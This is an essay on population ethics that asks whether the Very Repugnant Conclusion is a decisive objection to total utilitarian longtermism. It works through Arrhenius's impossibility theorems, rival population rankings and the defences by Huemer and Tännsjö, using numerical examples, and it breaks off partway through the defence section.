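# Is the Very Repugnant Conclusion a decisive objection to total utilitarian longtermism?

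## What the Very Repugnant Conclusion says and why total utilitarianism implies it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. Its central task is to find a population axiology, a theory that ranks populations as better or worse when their size and their members' welfare differ. Welfare here means how good a life is, as a whole, for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or something else, such as a list of goods that includes friendship and knowledge, but most results in the field hold on any of these accounts. The results do require a neutral level of welfare, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life better than neutral has positive welfare, and a bad life is one with negative welfare.

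Total utilitarianism is the simplest population axiology: one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use it as their example of an additive theory, on which the value of a world is the sum of what each individual in it contributes. If welfare lies on a single numerical scale, a large enough population with low but positive welfare always has a greater total than a smaller population with high welfare.

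Derek Parfit made this consequence famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called it the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely good lives is better. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), Gustaf Arrhenius traces the point back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. A barely good life has very low positive welfare; Parfit's phrase is "barely worth living". He imagined some such lives as muzak and potatoes, with nothing bad in them and hardly anything good, and others as having ecstasies that only just outweigh their agonies. Arrhenius adds the case of sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering.

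Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and in its strong form the most important consideration. Total utilitarianism supports it with a simple calculation. Suppose humanity could last another million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. That future would contain 100 trillion lives. If those lives are good, raising the chance of that future by one in a million would be worth, in expectation, as much as 100 million additional good lives. The calculation does not depend on who those people are or on whether anyone would be worse off if they never existed. Adding up welfare across lives leads to both this result and the Repugnant Conclusion, so an objection to one may also be an objection to the other.

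### From the Repugnant to the Very Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) cites J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, and presents them with a harder case, which he had named the Very Repugnant Conclusion in 2003. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of very bad lives, a population of those very bad lives plus enough barely good lives would be better than the excellent population, other things being equal. The number of barely good lives is chosen last, so it can be as large as needed, however many excellent lives there are and however numerous and miserable the very bad lives are.

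An example shows why total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose population A contains 10 billion lives at +100, for a total of 1 trillion. Population B contains 10 billion lives at −100, which sum to −1 trillion, and 3 trillion lives at +1, which sum to +3 trillion. B's total is 2 trillion, twice that of A, so total utilitarianism ranks B as better. Yet no life in B is better than +1, and 10 billion people in B have lives as far below neutral as the lives in A are above it.

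In this example, B has the greater total welfare once it contains more than 2 trillion barely good lives. In general, with n excellent lives at welfare a, m bad lives at −b, and barely good lives at e, B has the greater total once the number of barely good lives exceeds (na + mb)/e. More victims or worse suffering raise this threshold, but it is always finite.

Arrhenius suggests that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Very Repugnant one by giving suffering more moral weight than positive welfare. Whether this works depends on the kind of weight. Any fixed, finite weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed to make B better than A. If every unit of negative welfare counts tenfold, the 10 billion bad lives contribute −10 trillion, and 3 trillion barely good lives are no longer enough, since B's weighted sum is −7 trillion. But 12 trillion barely good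 lives bring the sum to +2 trillion, and B is again better than A. With a weight of one thousand, the break-even point is 1,001 trillion barely good lives.

Arrhenius's combination is still coherent, but it requires something stronger than a multiplier. One option is a lexical view, on which no amount of slight happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Another is to let the combined value of all happiness approach an upper limit while the disvalue of suffering has no limit. On the second view, more happiness is always a little better, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows, but enough suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Both views depart from ordinary total utilitarianism.

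### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Rejecting total utilitarianism would settle the matter if another theory avoided the conclusion and kept everything else that people believe about populations. Arrhenius set out to prove that none does, and in *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* (2003) he showed that no population axiology can avoid the conclusion while satisfying four other conditions. His later theorem reuses three of them. The fourth, Dominance Addition, was the weakest. It holds that a population does not get worse when everyone in it becomes better off and more people with positive welfare are added. Several authors reject this, for instance because the added people may bring great inequality into a population that had none.

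In his 2011 theorem, Arrhenius replaced Dominance Addition with a much weaker condition, Weak Non-Sadism, which only compares adding people with positive welfare to adding some number of horrible lives. To compensate, he slightly strengthened the condition that rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so that it also covers additions to an unaffected population, meaning people whose lives are the same whichever option is chosen. According to the theorem, no population axiology satisfies all five of the following conditions.

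| Condition | In plain words | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two populations of equal size, one is better if all its members share the same welfare and that level is higher than anyone's in the other. | Meets it: each person adds more to the sum. |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Lifting some large enough number of people from barely good to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one person a slight benefit, however badly off that person is. | Meets it: the large gains exceed the slight one. |
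| Non-Elitism | A slight loss to one of the best-off people is no worsening overall if enough worse-off people rise to the level that person falls to. | Meets it: the gains add up to at least the loss. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those bad lives. | Meets it: good lives raise the sum and bad lives lower it. |
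| Weak Quality Addition | Whatever population is already there, some group of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some group of very bad lives together with any number of barely good ones. | Fails it: enough barely good lives outweigh everything else. |

Arrhenius's proof is a dozen pages long. In 2016 the philosopher Teruji Thomas compressed it to a few lines in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, and his version is the easiest to follow. It uses three barely good welfare levels, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from lowest to highest. The argument starts with some excellent lives and a large group of lives at level 3, then changes the population step by step.

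1. Push a few of the people at level 3 down to horrible lives and raise the rest of that group to excellent ones. By repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority, the result is at least as good, provided that enough people rise.
2. Replace the horrible lives with a vast crowd at levels 1 and 2. By Weak Non-Sadism, the result is at least as good.
3. Bring all the excellent lives down to level 2 and everyone at level 1 up to it. By repeated use of Non-Elitism, the result is at least as good, provided that the crowd is large enough.
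4. Raise everyone from level 2 to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, the result is better.

The process ends with a huge population at level 3 that is better than the starting population. The starting population also included lives at level 3, which can count as the unaffected population. Adding many barely good lives to them is therefore better than adding the excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion with an unaffected population present. One more exchange like the one in step 1 makes some of the barely good lives horrible and others excellent. The newly excellent lives then join the unaffected population, so adding horrible lives and barely good ones is better than adding excellent lives, which violates Weak Quality Addition.

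While shortening the proof, Thomas found a mistake in it. Arrhenius's wording of Weak Quality Addition allows the very bad lives to be chosen after the unaffected population, but the proof needs them to be chosen first, because the size of that population depends on how many very bad lives there are and how bad they are. The repaired theorem therefore has to assume that a single group of very bad lives works for every unaffected population. Thomas considers the repaired result not much less repugnant than the original, and Elliott Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, adopts the stronger condition and still finds it compelling.

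Total utilitarianism requires a scale on which welfare can be added up. Arrhenius's theorem assumes far less, essentially that lives can be ordered from worse to better and that we can say when one is only slightly better than another. He contrasts it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. The usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to allow comparisons of welfare between people, but Arrhenius's theorem holds even with complete information about how people's welfare compares.

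### The assumption about welfare levels

Steps 1 and 3 repeat a slight, tolerable loss until an excellent life has become a barely good one. This presupposes that a finite number of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare, an assumption called Finite Fine-Grainedness. Carlson denies that Arrhenius is entitled to this assumption in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015), and Thomas raises a similar objection in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018).

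Carlson supports the challenge with a theory that meets all five conditions. He describes each life by a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods and the second for lower ones. The life with the higher first number is better, and the second number only breaks ties. A difference between two lives is slight only if their first numbers are equal. To compare populations, he adds up each number across all lives and compares the totals in the same way. Suppose that in the example above an excellent life is (10, 0), a very bad one (−10, 0) and a barely good one (0, 1). Population A then totals (100 billion, 0) and population B totals (−100 billion, 3 trillion). A is better because its first total is higher, and no increase in B's second total can change that.

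On this theory, which Carlson calls non-Archimedean totalism, more welfare is still always better. So total utilitarianism implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion only if enough small amounts of welfare add up to any large amount. Most total utilitarians assume this, but it is a claim about welfare that does not follow from the principle that we should add welfare up.

Against this claim, Carlson cites Parfit's judgment that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an endless life of muzak and potatoes, although every extra day of the latter would have some constant value. Thornley uses a similar case from Roger Crisp, in which a soul chooses between the life of Joseph Haydn and the mildly pleasant life of an oyster, extended for as long as the soul likes. Many people think that the oyster's life never becomes as good as Haydn's, however long it lasts. But such cases show only that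 one kind of small step, lengthening a mildly pleasant life, fails to make it as good as a splendid one. Arrhenius needs only one sequence that works, and he offers one that starts with a splendid life and repeatedly shortens it by a minute or two or adds a minor pain. It is hard to believe that such a life never becomes a poor one. Carlson could answer that at some point the life loses a whole kind of good, such as friendship, and that this loss is not slight. Thornley sets out a drawback of this answer in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. Given a further assumption about how much possible lives differ, the answer implies that there is some good life for which a population of such lives, however small, is not worse than a population of only slightly less good lives, however large.

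Thornley also has a reply that leaves the nature of welfare open. Every real choice involves risk, so in practice we need to rank prospects, each of which could result in different populations. He replaces the slight loss in Non-Elitism with a small increase in the risk of a loss, which may be as tiny as one in 10^100, and changes General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way. Enough of these increases turn a tiny risk into a certainty, so the contradiction returns even if welfare has gaps. If Carlson's theory ranks prospects by their expected value, it has to reject the new version of Non-Elitism. It then implies that no increase in lower goods, for however many people, could justify even that tiny risk of one person losing a higher good. A defender of the theory can accept this, but it is much harder to believe than the verdict about Haydn and the oyster.

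### Three readings of the theorem

The theorems are usually taken to show that at least one condition is false, but philosophers disagree about which. Total utilitarians reject Weak Quality Addition and accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Simon Knutsson, who denies that population ethics lacks a satisfactory theory, points out that the theorems assume positive welfare can counterbalance other people's suffering, as General Non-Extreme Priority requires. In his last work on the subject, Parfit proposed that many of the populations in such arguments are only imprecisely comparable, which would break the chain of steps. Arrhenius replies that Non-Elitism compares one slight loss with gains that are each at least as large, and that imprecision seems out of place there. One can also deny that "better than" is transitive, so that one population can be better than a second, and the second better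 than a third, without the first being better than the third. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) shows that the problem then reappears when we choose how to act, because we can face choices in which every option is wrong.

On a more pessimistic reading, the theorem is evidence that no satisfactory theory exists. Arrhenius leaned this way in 2011, writing that if consistency is necessary for moral justification, it seems that no moral theory can be justified. But if every theory has an unacceptable implication, the Very Repugnant Conclusion gives no special reason to reject total utilitarianism.

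We may also be able to explain the result away. In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in population ethics*, Thomas (2016) argues that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than sorites arguments. In a sorites argument, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. People blame the vagueness of the word "heap" and go on believing in heaps. If "better" is vague in the same way, a long chain of small trade-offs proves less than it seems to. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) offer deflationary replies to the worry that the theorems leave climate policy without guidance.

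Explaining the theorem away would strengthen the objection to total utilitarianism, because the theorem is the main reason to think that rival theories also have implications that are hard to accept. Total utilitarianism would still imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which follows from the arithmetic of populations A and B without the theorem. Carlson's escape from the theorem, if it succeeds, would have the same effect.

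### What "decisive" would require

An objection is decisive if it is sufficient reason by itself to reject a view. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a decisive objection to total utilitarian longtermism only if four claims are true.

1. The conclusion is false. Its repugnance is evidence for this, but the theorem sets that evidence against four other conditions that also look hard to deny.
2. Total utilitarianism implies it. This is a matter of arithmetic once small amounts of welfare can add up to any large amount.
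3. Some rival avoids the conclusion at a lower price. A rival has to give up another condition of the theorem or one of its background assumptions, so the comparison is between costs.
4. Longtermism depends on the total view. If other theories also make the far future a key moral priority, total utilitarianism could fall and longtermism survive.

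## Can any ranking of populations avoid it?

Arrhenius's theorem allows rankings that avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion but have other drawbacks. Welfare economists have defined several precisely enough that we can calculate both how they rank populations and what their drawbacks are. The table applies three of these rankings and total utilitarianism to the example from the previous section. Population A has 10 billion lives at +100, and population B has 10 billion lives at −100 and 3 trillion at +1. In the formulas, n is the number of people, u is a person's welfare and r is a person's rank, counted from the worst-off.

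| Ranking | Value of a population | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Σ u | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average utilitarianism | (Σ u)/n | 100 | 0.66 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, critical level 2 | Σ (u − 2) | 980 billion | −4.02 trillion |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, factor 0.9 | Σ 0.9^r × u | 900 | −900 |

All three alternatives to total utilitarianism rank A above B, and adding more lives at +1 to B would never change that.

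### Average and critical-level utilitarianism

On average utilitarianism, one population is better than another if and only if its average welfare is higher, so lives at +1 can never raise B's average above 1. But whether an added life makes a population better or worse then depends only on how it compares with the lives already there. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2024) gives the example of ten people at +10. Adding 100 people at +1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so average utilitarianism favors adding the bad life. This is an instance of what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones. Average utilitarianism also implies that if everyone is at −100, creating more people at −99 is an improvement, and that a single person at +101 is better than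 all of population A.

Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984 and later developed it with Walter Bossert. On this view, adding a life improves a population only if that life's welfare exceeds a critical level. If the level is 2, each life at +1 counts as −1 and makes B worse. But at the same critical level, ten billion tormented lives at −100 have a value of −1.02 trillion, and 1.03 trillion lives at +1 have a value of −1.03 trillion. The second population therefore ranks below the first, although every life in it is good for the person living it. This is an instance of the Very Sadistic Conclusion, which says that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse.

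A positive critical level may not even avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 2, a life at 2.01 contributes 0.01, so 10 billion lives at −100 together with a little over 200 trillion lives at 2.01 rank above A. Whether this is a case of the Very Repugnant Conclusion depends on whether a life at 2.01 is still barely worth living. Asheim and Zuber (2014) point out in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* that if "barely worth living" covers a range of welfare levels, the critical level must be at or above the top of that range to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising it that far widens the range of good lives that, in large enough numbers, rank below lives of torment.

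### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

Both of those conclusions arise because adding people at a given level can change the total without limit. Asheim and Zuber limit that change by ordering people from worst-off to best-off and multiplying the welfare of the person at rank r by β^r, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, the worst-off person's welfare is multiplied by 0.9, the next person's by 0.81, and so on. Their full formula also includes a critical level and a function that transforms welfare, which this example omits.

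Suppose a population contains ten lives at −100, which contribute about −586. The first life at +1 takes rank 11 and contributes 0.31. Each further life at +1 contributes less than the one before, and all the lives at +1 together never add more than about 3.1. No number of them can therefore make this population better than one of ten lives at +100, which has a value of +586. Asheim and Zuber prove that their ranking avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusion, and that adding a bad life always makes a population worse.

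One drawback is that adding a life worth living can make a population worse, even when nobody else is affected. A population of one person at +100 has a value of 90. If someone at +1 joins, the newcomer takes rank 1, the first person moves to rank 2, and the population's value falls to 81.9. This violates Parfit's Mere Addition Principle, on which adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes a population worse.

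A second problem concerns people who already exist. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, acknowledge that a slight gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses for any number of people who are better off. If β is 0.9 and there is one person at −100, 65 people at 0 and billions at +100, raising the first person to −99 is worth more than keeping all those billions from falling to +1. The ranking therefore violates General Non-Extreme Priority, one of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorem. Its results also depend on how well off the dead and the people of the distant future are, because their welfare helps determine everyone else's rank.

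A factor of 0.9 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would give more than 99% of the weight to the 50 worst-off people who ever live, so a serious version needs a factor much closer to 1. Spears and Stefánsson argue in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that such a factor removes most of the view's ability to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. They imagine adding one happy professor from our own time to a vast future full of people who are better off than we are, and they expect readers to agree that this does not make the world worse.

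That judgment requires β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the future contains 100 trillion people at +100, and the professor is at +50. The professor adds 50β but pushes everyone else up one rank, which multiplies the value of the rest by β. The addition avoids making things worse only if β^(100 trillion) is at least one half. With β at that minimum, no number of lives at +1 is better than 100 trillion lives at +100, so rank-discounting still avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about every excellent population. But with β that close to 1, population A has a value of about 1 trillion and population B of nearly 2 trillion, so rank-discounting agrees with total utilitarianism that B is better in the very example that made the conclusion look repugnant.

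Spears and Stefánsson make the same argument against number-dampened utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. A defender of either view can deny the judgment about the professor, perhaps because adding someone so much worse off than everyone else creates inequality. But the defender must then oppose creating many people who would be very happy by present standards.

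### Incomplete and lexical rankings

All the rankings so far are complete, meaning that of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) drops this assumption for populations of different sizes. On its rankings, one population is at least as good as another only if its critical-level value exceeds the other's by at least a threshold, which can depend on the difference in size. If the threshold is proportional to that difference, the ranking is equivalent to using a band of critical levels and calling one population better only when every level in the band supports this. The paper proves that if the neutral level lies strictly inside the band, such a ranking avoids the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions and satisfies the Mere Addition Principle.

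Their paper does not cover the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but its ranking is easy to apply to it. Take a band from −1 to 5. B has the higher value at a critical level of −1, and A has the higher value at 5, so the ranking does not put B above A, but it does not put A above B either. Nor does it put 3 trillion lives at +1 above 10 billion lives at −100, because the first population has the higher value at −1 and the second has the higher value at 5. That is a considerable weakness, since hardly anyone doubts that the first population is better.

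Sakamoto keeps completeness and proves that a ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. The same ranking can also treat everyone alike, count every gain as an improvement, never count a transfer from rich to poor as a loss, and change its verdicts without sudden jumps. His example sums two terms, a total that levels off at an upper bound and a geometric mean of welfare. The geometric mean is zero if anyone is at or below neutral. B contains bad lives, so A ranks higher if its lives are good enough. But adding one neutral life to a galaxy of trillions of happy people would also reduce the second term to zero. A second ranking compares bad lives first and uses good ones only to break ties, so no increase in happiness could make up for one additional, slightly bad life.

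Sakamoto finds these rankings unacceptable and shows that two slightly stronger demands rule them out. The first is that there should be no fixed positive welfare level at which enough lives outweigh any population of good lives. The second is that adding a better population should never be worse than adding a worse one. No ranking can meet both if it is continuous, counts every gain, does not penalise equality, and allows at least one case where adding a life leaves a population exactly as good as before.

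Jacob Nebel defends a lexical version of totalism in *Totalism without Repugnance*. Like Carlson, he changes how welfare adds up, so that no number of barely good lives sums to as much as an excellent one. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) object that, on Carlson's theory, one more minute of opera for one person could outweigh lifelong intestinal pain for everybody else. The objection assumes that opera is a higher good and severe pain only a lower bad. A lexical view can count severe pain among the higher bads, but it still needs a boundary between mild and severe pain.

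### Adding an unaffected population

Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that most of these escapes are illusory. Economists usually define the Repugnant Conclusion by comparing two complete populations with no members in common. But every real choice leaves some people unaffected, even if only the dead. Spears and Budolfson therefore broaden the Very Repugnant Conclusion so that the lives being compared are added to an unaffected population, which may be empty. A ranking implies the broader version if, for any excellent lives and any bad lives, there is some unaffected population to which adding the bad lives and enough barely good ones is better than adding the excellent lives.

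Their main theorem assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive and ignores who is who. It then adds two further requirements. The first is an axiom they call Aggregation: if enough people are at the same level of welfare, the lives of a fixed group of others make almost no difference. More exactly, the whole population is then worse than an equally large one with everyone slightly above that level, and better than an equally large one with everyone slightly below it. The second requirement is that the ranking satisfy at least one of two "sign axioms", which compare populations whose members are all equally well off:

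- The first sign axiom ranks a larger population above a smaller one if both have positive welfare and the larger one has the higher level.
- The second sign axiom ranks any population with positive welfare above any population with negative welfare.

Theorem 1 is that every such ranking implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion in its broader form. The proof starts with an enormous unaffected population at +0.1. If this population is large enough, Aggregation implies that adding 10 billion lives at +100 gives a worse result than an equally large population with everyone at +0.3. Adding 10 billion lives at −100 and enough lives at +1 instead gives a better result than an equally large population with everyone at +0.8. The population at +0.8 is both bigger and better off than the one at +0.3, so the first sign axiom ranks it higher. By transitivity, adding the bad and barely good lives is better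 than adding the excellent ones. For average utilitarianism, 5 trillion unaffected lives and 23 trillion lives at +1 are enough.

The argument needs far fewer people if the unaffected lives are bad. Spears and Budolfson give an example with 10 unaffected lives at −10 and a choice between adding 10 lives at +9 and adding 10,000 lives at 0.000001. The first option brings average welfare to −0.5 and the second to about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favours the second. We can turn this into a very repugnant case by adding 10 more lives at −10 to the second option. Its average is then about −0.02, still higher than −0.5, so average utilitarianism favours creating 10 miserable lives and 10,000 lives barely worth living over creating 10 good ones.

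Total utilitarianism ranks these options the other way round, since the totals are −10 and −199.99. It would rank the second option higher only if that option had more than 190 million of the barely good lives. If those lives were exactly neutral, no number would be enough, but average utilitarianism would still favour adding them. Budolfson and Spears conclude that total utilitarianism does no worse than average utilitarianism on the Repugnant Conclusion.

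Theorem 1 does not cover some rankings. Maximin, which compares populations only by their worst-off member, violates Aggregation, and so does rank-discounted utilitarianism. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level satisfies Aggregation but violates both sign axioms. To include these rankings, Spears and Budolfson define an "extended" very repugnant conclusion, in which the tiny benefits that outweigh the excellent lives can go to existing people as well as new ones, as long as nobody receives more than one. They prove that a much wider class of rankings, including all three of these, implies the extended conclusion.

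It applies differently in each case. With a critical level of 2, replacing 10 billion lives at +100 with 10 billion at −100 loses 2 trillion units of value, which is outweighed if slightly more than 2 trillion existing people gain one unit each. With maximin, any gain to one existing person at −200 outweighs the same replacement. With rank-discounting and a factor of 0.9, suppose 100 existing people are at −101. Raising them all to −100 adds about 9 units of value. Replacing the 10 billion excellent lives with 10 billion at −100 subtracts less than 0.05, because all of those lives are discounted from rank 101 upwards.

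### Does it matter that the conclusion is so widespread?

Spears and Budolfson infer that the Very Repugnant Conclusion should not count against total utilitarianism. They argue that if the original version disqualified a ranking, the version with unaffected people would too. Almost every ranking implies some version, and they do not believe that every ranking is unacceptable, so they conclude that the original version does not disqualify a ranking.

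The first step has some force. Someone appalled by the choice to create 10 billion tormented lives is unlikely to feel better about it after learning that many other people lived long ago. But it equates two rather different implications. Total utilitarianism favours the bad and barely good lives whoever else exists, even if nobody else does, as long as there are enough barely good ones. Average utilitarianism does so only for some unaffected populations. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived at an average of +10. Adding population A would raise the average to about 18, while adding B, with any number of lives at +1, would leave it below 1. The broad definition requires only that some unaffected population produce the repugnant verdict. A critic can reasonably hold that a theory is worse if it gives this verdict whatever the unaffected population.

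Sakamoto himself objects that the version with unaffected people does not necessarily conflict with intuition, and that many acceptable rankings violate the sign axioms. The second objection is true of critical-level utilitarianism, but that helps little, because this ranking violates the second sign axiom by placing some populations of good lives below populations of bad ones. The same fault underlies the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

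The extended conclusion is weaker evidence, at least against rank-discounting. In the example above, the benefits go to people who are even worse off than the tormented people the choice creates. Many people think relieving the worst suffering is especially urgent, but few would say the same of creating barely good lives. The extended conclusion is more damaging to critical-level utilitarianism, because the 2 trillion people who gain one unit each could already be living excellent lives.

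Spears and Budolfson assume that some ranking is acceptable. Since every ranking has some repugnant implication, they infer that the implication must be tolerable. Someone more confident that the implication is intolerable could instead infer that all the rankings are false, as on the pessimistic reading of Arrhenius's theorem. Both inferences are valid, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. To prefer the first, we need some independent reason to think that the Very Repugnant Conclusion could be true.

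## The case for accepting it

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers independent support for the milder Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, derives it from three premises that most people would accept if they met them on their own:

- **Benign Addition:** a world becomes better if everyone in it gains and new people with lives worth living are added.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** of two worlds with the same people, one is better if it has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare.
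- **Transitivity:** a chain of improvements is itself an improvement.

He applies them to three worlds.

| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| Mixed | The same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Equal | The same 100 million as in the mixed world, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Benign Addition implies that the mixed world is better than the small one, and Non-anti-egalitarianism implies that the equal world is better than the mixed one. The equal world is therefore better than the small one, although everyone in it has welfare 3 rather than 100.

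Most opponents reject Benign Addition. Huemer defends it with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. Some philosophers doubt that a person can be better off existing than never existing, but he points out that this hardly matters here, because the mixed world is better for the original million even if we ignore the newcomers' interests. If we count those interests, it is better for the newcomers too.

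In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) considers an argument of the same form and rejects the levelling step instead. In his version, the best-off people's welfare falls from 200 to 2, and they lose art, science, deep love and friendship. He believes that this loss makes the world worse, even though total welfare is greater and more equally shared. Huemer objects that such views could make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food, shelter and medical care.

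### The missing premise about offsetting

Huemer goes on to defend total utilitarianism, which he calls the Total Utility Principle. Whenever the equal world has slightly more total welfare than the small one, we can construct a suitable mixed world between them. He takes this to suggest that the world with the greater total is always better. That principle entails the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but Huemer never discusses the conclusion, and his three premises do not establish it. Everyone in his three worlds is glad to exist, so the argument does not show that adding bad lives is acceptable.

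A variant of Sakamoto's second ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It compares populations first by their sums of negative welfare and uses sums of positive welfare only to break ties. It is transitive, and it counts benign additions and levelling everyone at a higher average as improvements, so each step of Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion holds. But it ranks any population of excellent lives above any population that contains a bad life, which rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

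To get from the Repugnant Conclusion to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, we need to assume that adding any number of very bad lives does not make a population worse if enough barely good lives are added with them. Population A in the earlier example has 10 billion lives at +100. By the Repugnant Conclusion, a large enough population of lives at +1 is better than A. If we add 10 billion lives at −100 to that larger population, along with enough further lives at +1 to offset them, the result is at least as good as before, and therefore better than A.

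Huemer asserts something close to this premise later in his paper, when he argues that the value of extra happy lives does not diminish. He writes that enough happy lives can always compensate for a given number of unhappy ones. His example is a package of one slightly unhappy person and a million people who are at least slightly happy. If creating this package were bad, it would also be bad for humanity to continue, because more than one person in a million is unhappy in every generation. If creating one such package is not bad, creating many should not be bad either. This counts against the view that the value of happiness has an upper limit while the disvalue of suffering has none, because that view implies that enough copies of the package would eventually make the world worse.

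The example concerns slight unhappiness, while the Very Repugnant Conclusion concerns torment, but the argument can be extended. Some people's lives are terrible, and any long human future will probably contain more of them. Anyone who thinks such a future would still be good because of the good lives in it must think that ordinary good lives can offset some lives of torment. If enough barely good lives are better than those ordinary good ones, even when the tormented lives also exist, then barely good lives can offset torment too. Tännsjö argues in the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* that we need a total view of some kind to recognise how much it matters that happy life continues indefinitely.

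This is the best argument for the missing premise, because it starts from a belief that most people hold. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that humanity should continue only for the sake of people already alive, or who doubts that it should continue at all. Knutsson and others deny that happiness can offset the worst suffering, and Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) derives a similar claim from principles that seem plausible.

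Huemer's other arguments do not show that enough pleasant lives can make up for painful ones. He argues that ten minutes at a welfare level of 10 are as good as five minutes at 20, and that it makes no difference whether one person enjoys all ten minutes or two people enjoy five each. If so, doubling a population makes up for halving its average welfare, but he restricts this result to populations with positive welfare. He also argues that if creating someone with a painful life is bad, creating someone with a pleasant one should be good. Both could be true even if no amount of the good made up for the bad.

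### Tännsjö's defence

Torbjörn Tännsjö knowingly accepts the Very Repugnant Conclusion. His *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) begins with a stepwise argument for the milder Repugnant Conclusion. The first step makes everyone in an excellent population better off and adds people whose lives are good but less happy. The second levels out the differences, so that the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose, and adds another group with somewhat lower but still positive welfare. Repeating this second step leads to a vast population of barely good lives. The additions create inequality, but Tännsjö replies that the added people have no complaint, since they would otherwise not have existed and are glad that they do.

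The small steps make Parfit's answer harder to give, because nobody loses all the best things in life at once. In a similar argument by Parfit, the best-off fall only from 101 to 99 while far more people rise from 95 to 99. Parfit suggests that the two worlds are imprecisely equally good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but accepts it because he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible. However, Tännsjö's argument, like Huemer's, adds only people with good lives.

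Tännsjö's second line of defence is to question the intuition of repugnance. He proposes "cognitive psychotherapy" for moral intuitions, which means learning where they come from and relying only on those that survive this scrutiny. An intuition that fails may disappear, or it may persist but not count as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who understands optics.

Tännsjö adds a test, the principle of unrestricted instantiation. If the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant in itself, it should seem repugnant in every concrete case. Suppose the excellent population consists of ten billion blue whales that feed contentedly for eighty years and each accumulate 1,000 units of happiness. The larger population consists of ordinary people who sleep for a third of their lives, are depressed or anxious for another third, and each end up with a net total of 1 unit. Or suppose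 the excellent lives are much like ours but last for many centuries, while the larger population is made up of successive ordinary generations. Tännsjö doubts that the smaller population is obviously better in either case.

He then applies the test to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, an ordinary life of 80 years adds up to +1. The people with very negative welfare live slightly worse lives, which add up to −1 every 80 years, and they live for many hundreds of years. Their lifetime welfare is very low only because their lives are so long. At this rate, reaching the −100 of the earlier example would take 8,000 years. Tännsjö finds this version no more repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion, which he does not find repugnant.

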